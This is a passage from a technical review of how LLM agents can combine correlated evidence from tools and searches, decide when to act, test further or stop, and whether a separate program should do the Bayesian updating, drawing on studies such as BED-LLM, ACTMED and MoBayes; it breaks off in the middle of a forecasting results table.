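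Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a task that has a correct probability to compare with, which neither of the experiments above has. Two sources each produce three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and included all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. If the correlation is 0, three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports. At 0.3 they count as 1.7, at 0.6 they count as 1.3, and at 1 they count as one because they are copies.

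Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact posterior to within 0.001 in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning, gave three pure copies of one report about the weight of 2.9 independent reports. From a prior of 0.50, that would raise the probability to about 0.86 instead of the correct 0.65. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, mostly stayed too close to the prior.

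The two stronger models did less well when the prompt described the dependence in words instead of numbers, matching the exact posterior in 319 and 435 of 998 cases. That comparison is a little unfair, because the exact answer used numbers the models no longer had. But an ordinary agent is in a similar position, since search results don't come with a correlation.

### Ways to correct for dependence

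The most direct remedy is to condition on earlier returns, which means measuring the second suite's error rates separately for patches that passed the first suite and patches that failed it. In the example, a pass from the second suite has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 if the patch passed the first suite and 4 if it failed. This method is exact if the measurements are good, but it needs a lot of data. The earlier study of 200 patches included only 6 correct ones that failed the first suite, far too few to estimate how often the second suite passes such patches. With five tools, the developer would have to estimate the frequencies of 32 combinations of results for correct patches and 32 more for incorrect ones.

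Grouping returns by origin needs less data. The controller gives full weight to one return from each origin and little or none to the rest. In a test with invented claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, Metales and colleagues showed Phi-4 only one report from each detected group of copies. When the claims had spread by copying, the share of false claims it accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. It still accepted 34% of false claims when a model had reworded the copies and added invented details.

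It is hard to tell whether agreeing reports have the same origin. Suppose two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time. From even odds, the claim has a probability of 0.70 if one report is a copy and about 0.84 if the two are independent. Bara points out that the reports can be identical in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can always be right. Similar wording is a poor guide to shared origin. In Bara's experiment, rewording the reports changed the number of groups that a similarity program found by 1.4, while going from one real source to four changed it by 0.04. The rewording was deliberately artificial, but a controller does better to record origins as it goes, since it already has access to which sub-agents read the same page and which checks used the same model.

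Counting each origin once also discards evidence if the returns are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues told their models to use only the first report from each source. This instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies and less accurate when they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost exactly right without the instruction, and became less accurate with it whenever the correlation between reports was below 1.

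Modelling the dependence with covariances or a hidden blind spot avoids this loss. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest adding a hidden variable for the errors that an agent's messages share. Bara's results show that the model has to include all the main sources of dependence. Intervals that allowed only for the shared memo contained the truth 85% to 94% of the time, and those that also allowed for repeated reading errors contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

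*Tempering* is the crudest remedy and the easiest to apply. It raises each likelihood ratio to a power α below 1, so that every return moves the probability less. In the example, the correct ratio for two passes is 7.2, so

(4.5 × 4.5)^α = 7.2, which gives α = ln 7.2 / ln 20.25 ≈ 0.65

With this exponent, two passes raise the probability to 0.75, as they should. The same exponent gives wrong answers in other cases.

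| Returns | Product of the separate ratios | Correct ratio | Exponent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Two passes, dependent suites | 20 | 7.2 | 0.65 |
| Two failures, dependent suites | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.60 |
| A pass and a failure, dependent suites | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Two passes, same suite run twice | 20 | 4.5 | 0.50 |
| Ten passes, same suite run ten times | 3.4 million | 4.5 | 0.10 |

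An exponent of 0.65 lowers the posterior after a single pass from 0.66 to 0.53, even though a single return has no other return to depend on. When one return is a pass and another is a failure, the exponent moves the posterior in the wrong direction. It also only slows the growth of false confidence, since ten runs of the same suite would still have a combined ratio of over 17,000.

Papamarkou and colleagues propose a separate exponent for each source, which the controller adjusts as outcomes arrive, giving larger exponents to sources that predicted past outcomes better. This reduces the weight of inaccurate tools, but each exponent depends only on that tool's own record, so two accurate tools that always agree would both keep large exponents. Papamarkou and colleagues also suggest tuning the exponents on held-out tasks, which would reveal the problem if the tasks use the same combinations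 of tools. One could combine tempering with grouping by giving the first return from each origin its full weight and tempering only the later ones. In the example, the second pass would need an exponent of about 0.31.

### Contradictory returns

Contradictory returns need no special rule. If one of two independent suites passes the patch and the other fails it, the combined ratio is 4.5 × 0.125, or 0.56, in either order. The probability falls from 0.30 to 0.19 because a failure from these suites is stronger evidence than a pass. Two passes and one failure from three independent suites give a probability of 0.52, so a majority vote would approve a patch that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

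Dependence also matters when returns conflict. Suppose three pages support the claim that a library function is safe to use in parallel, and one page contradicts it. Each supporting page has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the contradicting page has a ratio of 1/3. If all four are independent, the combined ratio is 9, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.30 to 0.79. If the three supporting pages copied one source, they count as one page, so the combined ratio is 3 × 1/3, or 1, and the probability stays at 0.30.

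### Requiring one pass or all of them

Developers often replace the calculation with a fixed rule. Under an "all positive" rule, the agent accepts a patch only if every suite passes it, and under an "any positive" rule, one pass is enough. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of infection in sheep, calls these serial and parallel testing and gives their error rates:

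- all positive: sensitivity = sens₁ × sens₂ + cov(correct), and specificity = 1 − [(1 − spec₁) × (1 − spec₂) + cov(incorrect)]
- any positive: sensitivity = 1 − [(1 − sens₁) × (1 − sens₂) + cov(correct)], and specificity = spec₁ × spec₂ + cov(incorrect)

For 1,000 patches, of which 300 are correct, the rules give:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches accepted |
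|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suite | 0.90 | 0.80 | 270 | 140 |
| All positive, independent | 0.81 | 0.96 | 243 | 28 |
| All positive, dependent | 0.86 | 0.88 | 258 | 84 |
| Any positive, independent | 0.99 | 0.64 | 297 | 252 |
| Any positive, dependent | 0.94 | 0.72 | 282 | 196 |

Requiring every suite to pass catches more bad patches but also rejects more good ones, and accepting a patch that passes any one suite does the reverse. Positive dependence between the suites weakens both effects. A developer who required every suite to pass and assumed the suites were independent would expect to accept 28 bad patches but would accept 84.

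The "all positive" rule can save money, because the agent needs to run the second suite only on the 41% of patches that pass the first. An agent that rewords a search until some page supports its claim is applying the "any positive" rule, which lowers specificity. Both rules also discard information. Under the "any positive" rule, a patch that passes both suites gets the same verdict as one that passes only one, although their probabilities of being correct are 0.75 and 0.18 in the dependent case.

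The repeated stool test shows how misleading the independence assumption can be. A single test had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90. If the two tests had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive would have raised the sensitivity to 0.99 and lowered the specificity to 0.81. In the data, adding the second test lowered the specificity to 0.86, with 48 more false alarms, and the sensitivity stayed at 0.90 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. The true sensitivity is very uncertain because the group had only 10 cancers.

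## Deciding whether to call another tool, act or stop

An agent with a posterior of 0.66 still has to decide whether to merge a patch, reject it or run another test. Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) divided the possible probabilities of disease into three ranges. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without further testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between the two. For the coding agent, merging the patch corresponds to treatment.

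### The probability at which to act

Suppose first that no more tests are available. Merging a correct patch gains 1, merging a wrong one loses 3, and rejecting a patch gains and loses nothing. The units could be hours of a developer's time. If the patch is correct with probability p, the expected value of merging it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is positive when p is above 0.75, so that is the *action threshold*. In general,

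action threshold = loss from a wrong action / (loss from a wrong action + gain from a right one)

The gain depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. If the bug has taken a shop's website offline, merging a correct fix might gain 9 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 3/12, or 0.25. Doctors' thresholds vary in the same way. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers inferred thresholds from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV. The doctors would treat a stable hospital patient for tuberculosis when the probability of the disease was about 80%, but an unstable one when it was 3.4%.

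The gains and losses are hard to quantify. According to de Rooij and colleagues, thresholds calculated from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment are around 2% to 3%, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. This may be because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. Developers may have similar instincts. Someone who wants to be "95% sure" before merging is implying that a bad merge does 19 times as much harm as a good merge does good, and may disagree with that ratio when they see it.

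### When a test can change the decision

Running the test is a waste if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. Both of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds follow from this rule. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, and the suite's likelihood ratios are 4.5 for a pass and 0.125 for a failure.

- A pass raises the odds to 3 if they start at 3/4.5, or 0.67, which is a probability of 0.40.
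- A failure lowers the odds to 3 if they start at 3/0.125, or 24, which is a probability of 0.96.

The suite can therefore change the decision only if the probability is between 0.40 and 0.96. A penalty of 0.05 per run narrows this range to between 0.43 and 0.94.

The patch's probability of being correct starts at 0.30, which is below the range. A pass would raise it only to 0.66, so an agent with a single suite should reject the patch without testing it. But 0.66 is inside the range for a second, independent suite, and a second pass would raise the probability to 0.90. The first run is worthwhile only because it can lead to the second, so an agent that values each call separately would never run the first suite.

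The thresholds also assume that a test has just two results. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that treating a graded result as simply positive or negative makes doctors test too little. In the earlier mammogram example, a positive reading has an average likelihood ratio of 2.3, which raises a probability of 0.05 only to 0.11. The most serious category has a ratio of 46 and raises it to 0.71. If the action threshold were 0.50, the test would look useless under the two-result rule, although its strongest result would change the decision.

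### What a second suite is worth

The *value of information* is the expected value of the best decision after seeing a result, minus the value of the best decision now. Of 1,000 patches, 410 pass the first suite, of which 270 are correct and 140 are wrong. Merging all 410 would gain 270 and lose 420, so without more evidence the agent should reject them all, which has a value of zero.

If the second suite is conditionally independent of the first, 243 of the correct patches and 28 of the wrong ones also pass it. Merging these patches gives a net gain of 243 − 3 × 28 = 159, or 0.39 for each of the 410 patches tested. With the dependence assumed earlier, 258 correct patches and 84 wrong ones pass, and the net gain from merging them is 258 − 3 × 84 = 6, or about 0.015 per patch tested. If two more wrong patches had passed, the gain would be zero.

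If merging a correct patch is worth $20, the agent should pay up to about $7.80 to run the independent suite but only about 30 cents to run the dependent one. Both suites have the same sensitivity and specificity, so a developer who had measured only those could not tell which limit applied.

The first run also has a cost. Running the first suite on all 1,000 patches and the second on the 410 that pass takes 1,410 runs. If the suites are independent, the whole procedure is worthwhile when a run costs less than 159/1,410, or 0.11. If they are dependent, a run has to cost less than 0.004.

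A log of past runs doesn't directly show what a call was worth because, as Liu and colleagues point out, each run shows what happened either with the call or without it, never both. A developer can replay the same tasks with and without the call, or calculate its value from error rates as above. Letting the model decide when to call a tool is easier but unreliable. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) judges a call by whether the model needs help, whether the tool improves the result and whether the improvement justifies the cost. It concludes that GPT-5.5's decisions are "not yet principled".

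### Information gain and how it differs from value

Often nobody has put numbers on the gains and losses, or the agent is choosing among many possible explanations rather than deciding on one patch. A common substitute is to choose the call that should reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which for a claim with probability p is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

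Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.50, as for a fair coin, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The *expected information gain* of a call is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result. A single result can increase entropy, as the first pass does when it moves p from 0.30 to 0.66, which is closer to 0.50. But if the agent follows Bayes' rule, the average entropy after the result can't be higher than the current entropy.

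| Call | Probability before | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite, with no second suite available | 0.30 | 0.33 bits | 0 |
| Second suite, independent | 0.66 | 0.37 bits | 0.39 |
| Second suite, dependent | 0.66 | 0.14 bits | 0.015 |
| First suite again, same result every time | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |

The dependence between the suites cuts the information gain by a factor of less than 3 but the value by a factor of 26. Information gain doesn't depend on the action threshold, so a move from 0.30 to 0.66 counts as useful even if the agent would reject the patch at both probabilities. It also doesn't depend on whether the bug is in a log message or deletes customer data. It is a reasonable guide while the agent is still working out what is wrong, but when choosing whether to merge or reject, the agent should consider how bad each kind of mistake would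 be.

### Stopping after a series of tests

An agent with many possible tests also needs a rule for when to stop. The classic one is Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* from 1945. The agent multiplies the likelihood ratios as results arrive, accepts the claim when the product rises above an upper bound, rejects it when the product falls below a lower bound, and otherwise runs another test. If α is the acceptable chance of accepting a false claim and β the acceptable chance of rejecting a true one, the usual bounds are

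upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α)

*ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to repeated answers from a language model, uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.10 as an example, which gives bounds of 18 and 0.105. If the suites are independent, two passes have a combined ratio of 20, which is above the upper bound, so the agent accepts the patch. One failure has a ratio of 0.125, which is just above the lower bound, so the agent runs another suite.

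Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, provided the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. But its bounds don't account for the prior. After two passes, the probability that a patch is correct is 0.90 if 30% of patches are correct beforehand, but only 0.39 if 3% are. A Bayesian agent can instead use the costs to set bounds on the posterior. In the patch example, the second independent suite is worth 0.39. If the patch passes, a third is worth 0.16. After three passes the probability is 0.975, and one failure would lower it only to 0.83, still above the action threshold, so a fourth suite has no value by itself and the agent should merge the patch.

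In many standard statistical tests, stopping as soon as the evidence looks good enough inflates the error rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that a Bayesian posterior needs no correction for this because it depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the data, not on the reason for stopping. This holds only if the agent counts every result, including searches that found no support, and uses the right likelihood ratios. If an agent reruns one test suite and treats the runs as independent, every patch that passes the first run will cross Wald's upper bound on the second.

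Agents rarely meet Wald's conditions. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses the test to end debates between models, but each round builds on earlier ones, so the evidence is not independent. Wald's proof also covers only one source of evidence, as *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) notes, whereas an agent can usually choose among several tools.

Another option is to learn the stopping rule from data. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) had a cheap model draft an answer and an expensive one check and correct it. A small trained network then chose the cheap answer, the expensive answer or another round, up to four rounds in total. The system can return several answers, and its target is to include the right one in a set share of cases, such as 90%. On two sets of questions,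 it cost up to 30% less than other cost-saving methods with the same target. However, questions that neither model would have answered correctly in any round count as successes, so the system may include the right answer in far fewer than 90% of cases.

### Choosing questions with BED-LLM

Information gain is easy to calculate for one claim and a test with known error rates. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, extended it to open-ended problems by taking the probabilities from a language model. They tested the method mainly on the game of 20 Questions. Each turn has five steps:

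1. The model lists varied candidates for the answer. It then checks each one against every earlier question and reply, and the program discards any that conflict. The remaining candidates get equal probabilities.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and candidate, the model gives the probability of each reply. The program uses these to calculate the question's expected information gain.
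4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the reply to the history and starts again.

The calculation in the third step uses an equivalent form of information gain:

information gain = entropy of the reply − average entropy of the reply if the answer were known

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a famous man born in the 20th century. The reply to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97, because the candidates are split about evenly. Knowing who the person is would reduce that to 0.17, so the gain is 0.80. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as unpredictable, with an entropy of 0.89, but knowing who he is would barely help predict the reply, so the gain is only 0.01. Similarly, the result of a test that passes or fails at random is hard to predict, but running it gives no information about the patch.

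The table shows how often GPT-4o had the right answer by the end of the game, with 100 targets in each category.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70% | 50% | 42% |
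| BED-LLM, but with the model's unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |

BED-LLM succeeded more often than simply asking, by an average of 37 percentage points across six models. The last two rows show that the explicit calculation and the checks on the candidates both matter. Without the checks, models proposed answers they should have ruled out. GPT-4o mini, for example, suggested Rosa Parks after learning the person was a man. BED-LLM's advantage was smaller when the task was learning somebody's taste in films from five questions.

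These models are old, and newer reasoning models may need less help. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that mainly prepares for a better one. Choudhury and colleagues write that the same approach could choose searches or function calls, but another language model answered all the questions in their experiments. With a real tool, the model would have to predict what the tool returns under each hypothesis, including how often the tool is wrong.

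### Choosing medical tests with ACTMED

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, applied a similar idea to diagnosis and added a stopping rule. Their system, ACTMED, works as follows:

1. A language model estimates the probability of the disease from what is known about the patient.
2. For each available test, it simulates several plausible results.
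3. It estimates the probability of the disease again for each simulated result.
4. The program calculates the KL divergence between each new probability and the old one, averages these for each test, and divides by a measure of the test's cost.
5. A clinician reviews and carries out the test with the highest score.
6. The program adds the real result to the patient's record and repeats the process.

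For a consistent Bayesian, the average divergence in the fourth step equals the expected information gain, which is the expected fall in entropy. A language model's simulated posteriors may not average to its prior, so the two measures can rank tests differently. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues chose the divergence because a test can also lower entropy by reinforcing a confident mistake.

In one hepatitis case, a liver enzyme test called AST had the highest score in the first round, at 0.316. After that result, no remaining test scored above 0.028. ACTMED stops when no test is expected to shift the probability far enough toward 0.50, where the diagnosis would change. Suppose the probability is 0.90 and the developer requires a shift of half the distance to 0.50. That shift, from 0.90 to 0.70, has a divergence of 0.15, so ACTMED orders another test only if the test's average divergence is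 at least that high.

This rule can stop too early because it averages over a test's possible results. For example, a test might have a 5% chance of lowering the probability of disease from 0.90 to 0.10 and a 95% chance of raising it slightly. Its average divergence is about 0.10, so ACTMED would skip it, even though it would reverse the diagnosis for one patient in 20. If the test is cheap and the disease serious, skipping it is a mistake. Using a boundary of 0.50 also means treating a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad.

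The experiments covered about 1,000 patients and used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each patient could have at most three tests, and all tests had equal costs. For hepatitis C and diabetes, ACTMED was more accurate than random tests, the best fixed set of three or tests the model chose by itself. Kidney disease was easy for every method to diagnose. When the model chose by itself, it tended to pick the same tests for every patient. With the strictest stopping setting, GPT-4o used an average of 2.3 tests for hepatitis, 1.7 for diabetes and 1.0 for kidney disease, with accuracy comparable to or better than that of methods that used all three tests.

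ACTMED also beat the same models when they saw every test result, probably because the models misread some of the extra results. Part of ACTMED's advantage may therefore come from withholding results the models would have misread. A model that weighs evidence better would gain less from this.

### Training a search agent on information gain

BED-LLM and ACTMED leave the model unchanged and calculate the gain before every call, which takes many extra model queries. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, instead used information gain to train a model to search better. During training, the model answers a question several times with the retrieved pages and several times without them. Another model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the search earns a reward of

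ln(probability of the correct answer with the pages) − ln(probability without them)

The reward is 1.1 if the pages raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, and −0.7 if they lower it from 0.2 to 0.1. Hu and colleagues decided against rewarding a fall in entropy because a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer would also be rewarded. Calculating their reward requires the correct answer, which is available in training but not when the agent is in use.

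The full reward also includes a point for a correct final answer. On seven sets of questions, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 29.9% when trained on final answers alone and 34.6% when the search reward was added at a weight of 0.6. Other weights gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, with no clear trend. The search reward probably helps, but the best result may be partly luck. The reward doesn't include the price of a search, so a developer who pays per search would need to subtract it.

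### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

An action threshold doesn't help if the agent states a probability below it, such as 0.60, and merges the patch anyway. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' decisions fit their stated probabilities. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

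Yamin and colleagues didn't tell the models how bad each mistake would be or assume how the models weighed mistakes. They relied on two conditions that should hold for any sensible weighting. First, the stated probability should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient has the condition, so adding the model's decision should not improve the prediction. Second, as the stated probability rises, the decisions should shift toward those that make more sense if the patient has the condition.

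The first condition failed for all 16 combinations of model and task, so the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities did not. The amount was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Some of this reduction may be due to noise, because if a model's stated probability varies between conversations, any second answer will add information.

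The second condition held clearly in 9 of the 16 combinations and failed clearly in one, Llama on fever. The other six were consistent with decisions that stayed the same or shifted in the right direction. So the stronger models' stated probabilities are a fairly good guide to their decisions.

Meeting both conditions still isn't enough for a developer, because a model that always acts at 0.50 could meet them and would merge far too many patches when the right threshold is 0.75. To check for this, a developer would have to state in the prompt how bad each kind of error is and see whether the model's decisions change at the right probability. Yamin and colleagues also found that the probability a model gave before learning a further piece of patient information often didn't match the weighted average of the probabilities it gave for each possible value of that information. Calculations of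 a test's value depend on that average, so a model that estimates the value from its own probabilities may get it wrong even if its final decisions are sensible.

A developer can enforce the threshold by having ordinary code compare the model's stated probability with 0.75. The action will then always be consistent with that probability, but it won't reflect any information that would have shown up only in the model's own decision.

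## Whether the model or a separate program should do the updating

Code that compares a probability with 0.75 still needs a probability to compare. For a patch that has just passed its tests, an agent can get one in four ways:

1. The model reads the test output along with everything else in its context and judges how likely the patch is to be correct. Most current agents work like this.
2. The model also keeps a written *belief state*, a short record of its current probability and the main evidence on each side, and rewrites it after every return.
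3. A controller outside the model stores the prior of 0.30, looks up the suite's likelihood ratio of 4.5 and multiplies. It can learn the likelihoods from past results or ask a model for them.
4. A developer trains the model to weigh evidence better, and then relies on its judgment.

### The case for a controller

Papamarkou and colleagues argue for the third design. Their main reason is that a language model's built-in probabilities are about words, not about the facts the agent's decision depends on. A model can assign nearly all its probability to one ending of a sentence about the patch when it is still unclear whether the patch works. It can also spread its probability across several wordings of the same correct answer. A controller only has to track the few quantities that matter for the decision, and developers can check its probabilities against outcomes.

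When tool i returns a message z, the controller updates its belief r in each possible state of the world y:

new r(y) ∝ old r(y) × P(z | y)^αᵢ

The symbol ∝ means that the controller then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a claim that is either true or false, this is the odds rule with a tempered likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^αᵢ

Their first example is an assistant that writes a Python function. One agent drafts the code, another finds similar examples, a third scans the draft for security flaws, and a test runner checks it. The controller tracks the probability that the draft will pass all its tests. Suppose a similar scanner examines the patch, and its warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. At full weight, the warning lowers the probability that the patch is correct from 0.30 to 0.10. If the likelihood ratio is raised to the power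 of 0.5, the probability falls only to 0.18.

The controller sets the exponents from each tool's record. After every task, it adds to the tool's total loss, L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the tool's message implied for the true outcome. Each tool then gets a weight of exp(−βL), where β sets how strongly the controller reacts to losses, and the exponents are proportional to these weights.

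As written, this rule penalizes a tool for being called more often. Suppose the scanner is the better tool, with an average loss of 0.50 per call compared with 0.60 for a reviewing model. After 50 calls each, with a β of 0.1 and exponents that add up to 1, the scanner's exponent is 0.62 and the reviewer's is 0.38. If the controller had called the scanner 100 times and the reviewer 50, the scanner's total loss would double and its exponent would be 0.12. Using the average loss per call would fix this. The scheme is only meant as an illustration.

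Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a controller only moves the difficulty elsewhere, since somebody still has to learn P(z | y) from past messages and outcomes. They also accept that calculating the exact value of every possible sequence of calls would take too long, and suggest looking one step ahead or training a model to estimate the value. They answer the concern that a bare probability hides the reasons for a decision by pointing out that the system can also keep the messages and explanations.

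Some researchers want to make the language model itself Bayesian, with probabilities over its billions of parameters. This has so far taken too much computation, and the agent would still have to weigh costs and risks when choosing what to do. Others favor reinforcement learning or worst-case methods, which can choose actions without tracking probabilities. The argument for explicit probabilities is that they make it easier to decide when more information is worth gathering and when to hand over to a person.

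They concede much of the third view, that ordinary prompting works well enough. They see little evidence that a lack of explicit probabilities holds current agents back, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. They expect a controller to become useful as tasks get longer and agents have more tools, because uncertainty builds up and more of the evidence is correlated. Their paper has no experiment to support this prediction. Two other studies compared updating by a program with updating by a model and got opposite results.

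### A program that diagnoses and a model that only reads

*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) completely separates handling language from updating probabilities, in a system that interviews a patient and suggests a diagnosis. The language model turns each answer into a finding, such as "fever: yes", and puts the next question into words. It is never given the probabilities. A separate program holds a table with the prior probability of each disease and the probability of each finding given each disease. It updates after every answer, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and stops when one disease's probability reaches a set threshold. If none does before the questions run out, the program gives no diagnosis.

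MoBayes also carries doubts about the model's reading into the result. The model labels each reading with one of five confidence levels, and the program converts the label to a number c. A clear "no" gets 1, and "I think so" gets 0.5. The program then replaces the usual likelihood with

c × P(finding | disease) + (1 − c)

Suppose a finding has a probability of 0.9 under one disease and 0.1 under another. A clear answer has a likelihood ratio of 9, but when c is 0.5 the ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. This calculation is equivalent to the earlier formula for a test log with its last line missing, with λ = 1/(1 − c), so a coding agent could treat an unclear log the same way.

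The main benchmark was DDXPlus, a large set of synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases. Kesmen and colleagues calculated the likelihoods from counts in about a million training records, then tested the system on other patients, using two simulators in which language models played the patients. They also used AgentClinic, whose cases come from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. AgentClinic has no training records, so GPT-5.4 nano supplied the likelihoods. The table shows how often each system's first choice was the right disease, with 50 patients per benchmark.

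| System | DDXPlus, first simulator | DDXPlus, second simulator | AgentClinic | Cost per patient (first simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 60% | 58% | 60% | 19.6 cents |
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 80% | 76% | 1.4 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 60% | 60% | 66% | 25.0 cents |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74% | 84% | 78% | 1.6 cents |

With the first simulator, MoBayes using GPT-5.4 nano gave a diagnosis for 96% of patients and was right in 81% of those cases. GPT-5.4 alone gave a diagnosis for 78% and was right in 64% of those. A developer can also change the threshold to get fewer but more accurate diagnoses. At 0.95, MoBayes diagnosed 64% of patients and was right in 88% of those cases.

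An explicit posterior can still be miscalibrated. Kesmen and colleagues tried six language models as readers. Depending on the model, between 83% and 97% of the diagnoses with a posterior of at least 0.95 were right, and five of the six models were at 90% or below. One likely cause is that the program treats findings as conditionally independent. Another is bad input, which can lead to a wrong diagnosis even when the program updates correctly. Across the six models there were 83 wrong diagnoses, and in 41 of those cases the conversation had produced at least three "yes" answers about findings that were not in the patient's record.

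The researchers also compared MoBayes with other diagnostic systems, all running on GPT-5.4 nano, with 100 patients per benchmark. One was just a prompt that told the model to state its probabilities and update them with likelihood ratios. Another was MEDDxAgent, which searches medical papers and looks up similar cases.

| Method | DDXPlus, first simulator | DDXPlus, second simulator | AgentClinic |
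|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes | 82% | 81% | 70% |
| Prompt to update with Bayes' rule | 60% | 41% | 63% |
| MEDDxAgent | 45% | 56% | 71% |
| MEDDxAgent without its searches | 41% | 39% | 80% |

MoBayes did much better than the other methods on DDXPlus, where its likelihoods came from real counts. On AgentClinic, where a small model had guessed the likelihoods, it scored 10 points below the best competing method.

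### How much the setup favors the program

MoBayes could only choose among the diseases in its table, and every patient had one of them. The standalone models named diseases from memory, and anything outside the list counted as wrong. This gave MoBayes an advantage, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 nano the list of diseases, it was right for only 40% to 45% of patients on the three benchmarks. They didn't repeat this with the larger models, which might have made better use of the list. In another test they cut the DDXPlus list to random subsets. MoBayes scored 82% with 10 diseases and 78% with 40, so a shorter list hardly helped.

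The synthetic patients are a bigger concern. The training records and the test patients came from the same source, so the table's likelihoods were about as accurate as they could be. Likelihoods would be less accurate for a hospital that borrowed its table from elsewhere, or for a developer who measured a test suite on last year's patches.

Kesmen and colleagues tried to remove the program's information advantage by taking its likelihoods from the same large model that played the competing doctor. GPT-5.4 filled in a table of likelihoods for 18 diseases and, in a separate step, supplied the probabilities from which the researchers drew 50 patients. They then repeated the process with Gemini 3.1.

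| System | GPT-5.4's table and patients | Gemini 3.1's table and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 72% | 70% |
| MoBayes with a small model | 70% | 64% |
| Small model alone | 52% | 62% |

The MoBayes paper concludes that the gains come from the architecture rather than from better information, but its results don't support this. When both relied on the same model's knowledge, the large model alone did slightly better than MoBayes, by one patient in the first comparison and three in the second. The simulated patients also suited MoBayes, because the researchers drew each symptom independently, as the program assumes, whereas real symptoms tend to occur together.

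The test does show that a small model, at about a tenth of the price per token, can get close to a large model's accuracy if the large model writes its knowledge into a table once. But the table may work less well on patients from a different source. When MoBayes used one model's table on the other model's patients, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% with GPT-5.4's table and from 64% to 42% with Gemini's, partly because each table lacked about half of the other's findings.

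### Likelihoods guessed from search results

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested explicit updating on messier evidence. The agent searches the web and forecasts yes-or-no questions, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. The study scores forecasts with the *Brier Index*, which rescales the Brier score so that higher is better:

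Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always answers 0.50 scores 50.

For 80 questions, Murphy replayed the searches that the agent had already made and let a program do the updating. Gemini 3 Flash read the results of each search and rated from 0 to 10 how typical they would be if the answer turned out to be yes. In a separate call, it did the same for no. The program turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio:

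(rating for yes + 0.5) / (rating for no + 0.5)

It then raised each ratio (1.9 for ratings of 8 and 4, for example) to an exponent α and multiplied the starting odds by all the results. The starting odds came from a prediction market or were even. Murphy tried eight versions, which differed in what Flash saw when it gave its ratings. The table shows four of them, each with the exponent that worked best.

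| Method | Best exponent | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only | none | 63.1 |
| Program, Flash sees the search results alone | 0.05 | 63.1 |
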